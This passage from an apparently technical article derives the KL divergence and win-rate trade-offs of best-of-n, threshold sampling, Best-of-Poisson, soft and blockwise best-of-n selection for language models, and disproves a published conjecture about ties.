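Let w be the probability that a base response reaches the threshold. Threshold sampling makes every response that reaches it 1/w times as likely and never returns the others. As with the policy that keeps only the top 1/n of responses, the KL divergence is the log of this factor:

KL divergence = log(1/w).

For the win rate, compare the returned response with a fresh one from the base policy. The fresh response misses the threshold with probability 1 − w, and then it loses. Otherwise both responses come from the same distribution, so each has an even chance, with a tie counting one half. Therefore

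win rate = (1 − w) + w/2 = 1 − w/2.

Both results are exact even when scores tie, as with a yes-or-no question or a coarse grader, where the best-of-n formulas fail. Ties only limit the choice of w. If a five-point judge gives each score equally often, w can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. With a pass/fail reward, w is the pass rate, and threshold sampling has exactly the divergence and win rate that best-of-n approaches for large n.

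### Estimating the divergence from the number of tries

In practice w is usually unknown, but the number of tries M contains information about it. Beirami and colleagues estimate the KL divergence by the harmonic number

H_(M−1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M−1),

with H_0 = 0. A run that succeeds on the first try gives an estimate of 0, and one that succeeds on the fifth gives 2.08 nats.

The average of this estimate is exactly log(1/w). The sum includes 1/i only if the first i tries all fail, which has probability (1−w)^i. Its average is therefore the sum of (1−w)^i/i over all i ≥ 1, which is the power series for −log w. The more obvious estimate, log M, is too low on average, by about 0.58 nats when w is small.

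A similar calculation gives the variance of the harmonic estimate as the sum of (1−w)^i/i². This never exceeds π²/6, so the standard deviation is at most about 1.28 nats for any threshold. Averaging 165 runs reduces it to at most 0.1 nats. For best-of-n with one rare best answer and n = 10,000, the estimator based on response probabilities needed almost 1,100 runs for the same precision. The harmonic estimate also works when the model's probabilities are unavailable, since it uses only the number of samples drawn.

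### Threshold sampling costs more divergence and fewer draws

Suppose scores never tie and the goal is a win rate of 0.8. Best-of-4 reaches it with a divergence of 0.636 nats. Threshold sampling reaches it with w = 0.4, at a divergence of log 2.5, or 0.916 nats. At a divergence of 0.636 nats, threshold sampling has a win rate of only 0.735.

To match best-of-n for any n, threshold sampling needs w = 2/(n+1), so its divergence is log((n+1)/2). This exceeds the KL formula by

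(n−1)/n − log(2n/(n+1)),

which approaches 1 − log 2, or about 0.31 nats, as n grows. Threshold sampling spends its divergence less efficiently because it makes a response just above the threshold as likely, relative to the base policy, as the very best one. Best-of-n favors higher ranks gradually.

Threshold sampling does better than best-of-n when the main constraint is computation rather than divergence. It takes 1/w draws on average, so it reaches a win rate of 0.8 with an average of 2.5 draws, while best-of-n needs 4. For high win rates it needs about half as many draws as best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues therefore consider it the more effective way to raise reward with a fixed amount of computation. But a single run can take much longer than average, and a server that generates responses in parallel will often generate more than it needs.

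### The best possible trade-off

The policy with the lowest KL divergence for a given win rate multiplies the probability of a response with rank u by a factor proportional to exp(λu). A larger λ favors high ranks more strongly. When scores never tie, the factor is λ·exp(λu)/(e^λ − 1), and integrating over the ranks gives

- win rate = 1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ
- KL divergence = λ × win rate − log( (e^λ − 1)/λ ).

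The proof that nothing does better takes one step. Let g be the density of the rank under some other policy. The KL divergence of g from the exponential density equals

KL(g‖uniform) − λ × (average rank under g) + log( (e^λ − 1)/λ ).

This can't be negative, so the other policy's divergence is at least λ times its win rate minus log((e^λ − 1)/λ). If the two policies have the same win rate, this lower bound equals the exponential policy's divergence.

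The bound also holds when scores tie. As before, each score gets an interval on the line from 0 to 1. We spread the policy's probability for that score evenly over the interval. The win rate is then the average position under the resulting density, and the density's divergence from uniform is no larger than the policy's own divergence. The same argument therefore applies to this density.

For a win rate of 0.8, λ is about 4.80 and the lowest possible divergence is 0.617 nats. Best-of-4 uses 0.02 nats more. Here is the comparison for other values of n, without ties and in nats:

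| n | Win rate | Threshold sampling | Best-of-n | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.405 | 0.193 | 0.173 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.916 | 0.636 | 0.617 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 2.140 | 1.835 | 1.833 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 3.481 | 3.175 | 3.174 |

The KL divergence of best-of-n exceeds the minimum needed for the same win rate by at most 0.024 nats, and the gap is largest near n = 3. The loss in win rate is also small. The best policy with the same divergence as best-of-4 would win 80.4% of the time instead of 80%.

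Best-of-n comes so close to the optimum because its factor, n·u^(n−1), is almost exponential near the top of the ranking, where most of the returned responses lie. It differs from the optimal policy's factor mainly at the bottom. At a win rate of 0.8, the optimal policy keeps the worst responses at about 4% of their base probability, while best-of-4 reduces them to almost nothing. This further reduction adds some divergence but very little win rate.

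A user may still want to avoid the worst responses. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, without ties, best-of-n is the same as the policy that reweights responses by exp(β × score) if and only if the score is the log of the rank, up to a shift and a change of scale. One direction is easy to check, since n·u^(n−1) equals n·exp((n−1)·log u). Best-of-n is therefore exactly optimal for a user who values responses by the log of their rank, which heavily penalizes very low ranks.

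Gui and colleagues had already proved in 2024 that a suitable increasing transformation of the reward gives the best trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, and that best-of-n is "essentially equivalent" to a policy trained on a transformed reward. They also call best-of-n Pareto-optimal, meaning that no policy has a higher win rate without a higher divergence. This is true only up to the small excess in the table.

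With only a few possible answers, best-of-n can be slightly further from the optimum. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, the model has three answers with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, from worst to best. Best-of-4 has a win rate of 0.717 at 0.445 nats, while the optimal policy reaches that win rate at 0.413 nats. The optimal policy returns the worst answer 4.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for best-of-4. (The paper lists the answers' chances of beating a fresh draw as 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95, but its definition gives 0.15, 0.6 and 0.95.) Apart from the base policy, threshold sampling has only two settings for this model, with win rates of 0.65 at 0.357 nats and 0.95 at 2.303 nats.

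For a pass/fail reward, best-of-n with random tie-breaking achieves the highest possible win rate for its divergence. This is because the pass rate alone determines the win rate, and it also determines the divergence of any policy that, like best-of-n, keeps the base policy's proportions among passing and among failing responses.

### A random number of draws

Khalaf and colleagues get closer to the optimum by making the number of draws random. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, takes one draw plus a further number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and returns the highest-scoring response. (The Poisson distribution describes how many events occur in a fixed time if they happen independently at a constant rate.)

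The best rank is at most u if the first draw is at most u and no further draw is above it. The number of further draws above u is itself Poisson, with mean μ(1−u), so none occurs with probability e^(−μ(1−u)). Multiplying the two probabilities gives u·e^(−μ(1−u)), and differentiating gives the density

(1 + μu) × e^(−μ(1−u)).

Apart from the factor 1 + μu, this is the exponential shape of the optimal policy.

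Khalaf and colleagues report that the divergence of Best-of-Poisson exceeds the lowest possible value for the same average score by at most 0.007 nats. They found this limit numerically and did not prove it. Their own formulas give a smaller maximum excess of about 0.0007 nats. Both figures depend on their assumption that scores are unique and evenly spread. If scores never tie, their ranks satisfy this assumption, so the result also applies to win rates, but it does not apply to average scores with a different distribution.

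To reach a win rate of 0.8, Best-of-Poisson needs 4.67 draws on average, two thirds of a draw more than best-of-4, but its KL divergence is 0.019 nats lower. A more practical advantage is that μ can take any positive value, so the strength of selection can vary smoothly, whereas best-of-n requires a whole number of draws.

### A conjecture about ties, and why it fails

When scores never tie, best-of-n lies on the curve of win rate against KL divergence given by the two formulas. Beirami and colleagues conjecture (Conjecture 7.2 of their paper) that best-of-n never lies above this curve for any base policy. If the conjecture holds, repeated answers can't give best-of-n a higher win rate for its divergence than the formulas predict.

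Their two-answer example agrees with this. For large n, best-of-n approaches a win rate of 0.75 at a divergence of 0.693 nats. The curve reaches 0.75 at only 0.432 nats, and at 0.693 nats it allows a win rate of 0.812.

Other cases contradict the conjecture. The earlier example used eight answers, but four are enough. If the worst answer has probability 0.4 and the three better ones have 0.2 each, all with different scores, best-of-2 returns them with probabilities 0.16, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36. Its KL divergence is 0.1592 nats and its win rate is 0.652. On the curve, that win rate requires 0.1616 nats, so best-of-2 lies above the curve.

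The failure comes from the bottom of the ranking, where best-of-n spends divergence for almost no gain. Suppose the worst response has probability a, and the others never tie. Compared with a policy without any ties, merging the lowest ranks into one response changes two things:

- the KL divergence falls by a^n × (log n − (n−1)/n)
- the win rate falls by a^(n+1) × (n−1)/(2(n+1)).

For small a, the loss of win rate is much smaller than the saving in divergence, because it contains one more factor of a. Moving down the curve from the point for n gives up at least n²/((n−1)(n+1)²) of win rate for each nat saved. Merging gives up less than that whenever

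a < 2n² × (log n − (n−1)/n) / ( (n−1)²(n+1) ).

The limit is 0.515 for n = 2, 0.45 for n = 4 and 0.10 for n = 64. If we replace the other responses with enough rare ones, this becomes an example with finitely many responses. The conjecture therefore fails for every n ≥ 2.

The violations are small. With n = 2 and a = 0.35, best-of-n beats the curve by about 0.008 nats, and for large n the factor a^n makes the difference negligible. No example can beat the curve by more than 0.024 nats, because no policy, with or without ties, can beat the exponential policy's trade-off, and that trade-off is always within 0.024 nats of the curve. Anyone who needs a guaranteed upper bound on the win rate at a given divergence can use this trade-off instead of the conjectured limit. Beirami and colleagues also prove an upper bound, but it is useful only when all responses are rare. For the four answers above,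 it allows any divergence, even zero.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n samples and picks one with probability proportional to exp(β × score). As n grows, it approaches the policy that reweights the whole base distribution by the same factor. If the scores are ranks, that policy has the highest win rate possible for its KL divergence.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling* bounds the KL divergence of the target policy from soft best-of-n by log(1 + V/n), where V is the variance of exp(β × score) under the base policy divided by the square of its mean. When the scores are ranks and β = 4.80, which gives the target policy a win rate of 0.8, V is 1.44, so the bound is 0.31 nats at n = 4 and 0.014 nats at n = 100. Best-of-4 has the same win rate, and its divergence from the base policy is only 0.02 nats higher than the target policy's, so using a hundred draws to remove that excess would make little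 sense.

An unreliable reward model is a better reason to soften the selection. In an experiment with Olmo-2 1B, a small language model, Aminian and colleagues found that ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n when the reward model was weak, and that soft selection reduced this decline. Their upper bound on the KL divergence of soft best-of-n, discussed earlier, grows in proportion to β when β is small.

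Liu, Wan and Gündüz (2026), in *ExpBoN*, propose a variant with a smaller bound in that range. It multiplies each score by β, adds an independent random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and returns the response with the highest total. Its KL divergence from the base policy is at most the smaller of log n and β²Δ²/2, where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. For scores between 0 and 1, n = 64 and β = 0.1, this bound is 0.005 nats, while the bound of Aminian and colleagues for ordinary soft best-of-n is 0.098 nats. Since the variant returns one of its n draws, the KL formula log n − (n−1)/n can replace log n in the bound.

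The exponential noise also makes the output approach its target faster. When a response's total exceeds the level that the highest possible score would have without noise, the excess has the same distribution for every response, because the exponential distribution is memoryless. If any total exceeds this level, the returned response therefore has exactly the target distribution. With ranks as scores and β = 4.80, one draw exceeds the level with probability 0.207, so at least one of 20 draws does so 99% of the time.

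In an example with three answers and n = 10, Liu and colleagues calculate that the target's divergence from their policy is 0.0004 nats, compared with 0.006 for ordinary soft best-of-n. They point out that getting closer to the target may not help when the reward model is badly wrong, because the target is then wrong too.

### Selection block by block

Selection can also happen before the response is complete. Blockwise best-of-n draws n continuations of B tokens each, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats from there until the response ends. The grader must therefore be able to score unfinished responses.

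Beirami and colleagues prove that

KL divergence ≤ (expected number of blocks) × (log n − (n−1)/n).

The proof uses the chain rule. The log of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of a response is the sum of the corresponding logs for its blocks. Given the text so far, each block is an ordinary best-of-n choice, so its divergence is at most log n − (n−1)/n. The expected number of blocks in the bound is taken over responses from the blockwise policy, so if the score favors long answers, selection increases the number of blocks and raises the bound.

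For a 200-token response generated in four blocks with n = 4, the upper bound on the KL divergence is 4 × 0.636 = 2.55 nats. Choosing among complete responses would need about 34 draws for the KL formula to give that value, while the blockwise method generates only as many tokens as four complete responses. This is consistent with Beirami and colleagues' remark that blockwise selection generally reaches similar trade-offs with a tenth of the draws. The blockwise result is usually not one of n independently drawn responses, so neither the KL limit for choosing among n complete responses nor the win-rate ceiling of n/(n+1) applies.

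Very short blocks make the bound loose for the same reason that short answers do. With one-token blocks, the bound for the same response is 127 nats, but the preceding text nearly determines many of the tokens. If the top-scoring next token has a probability of 90%, selection can add at most log(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, at that step, while the KL formula gives 0.636.
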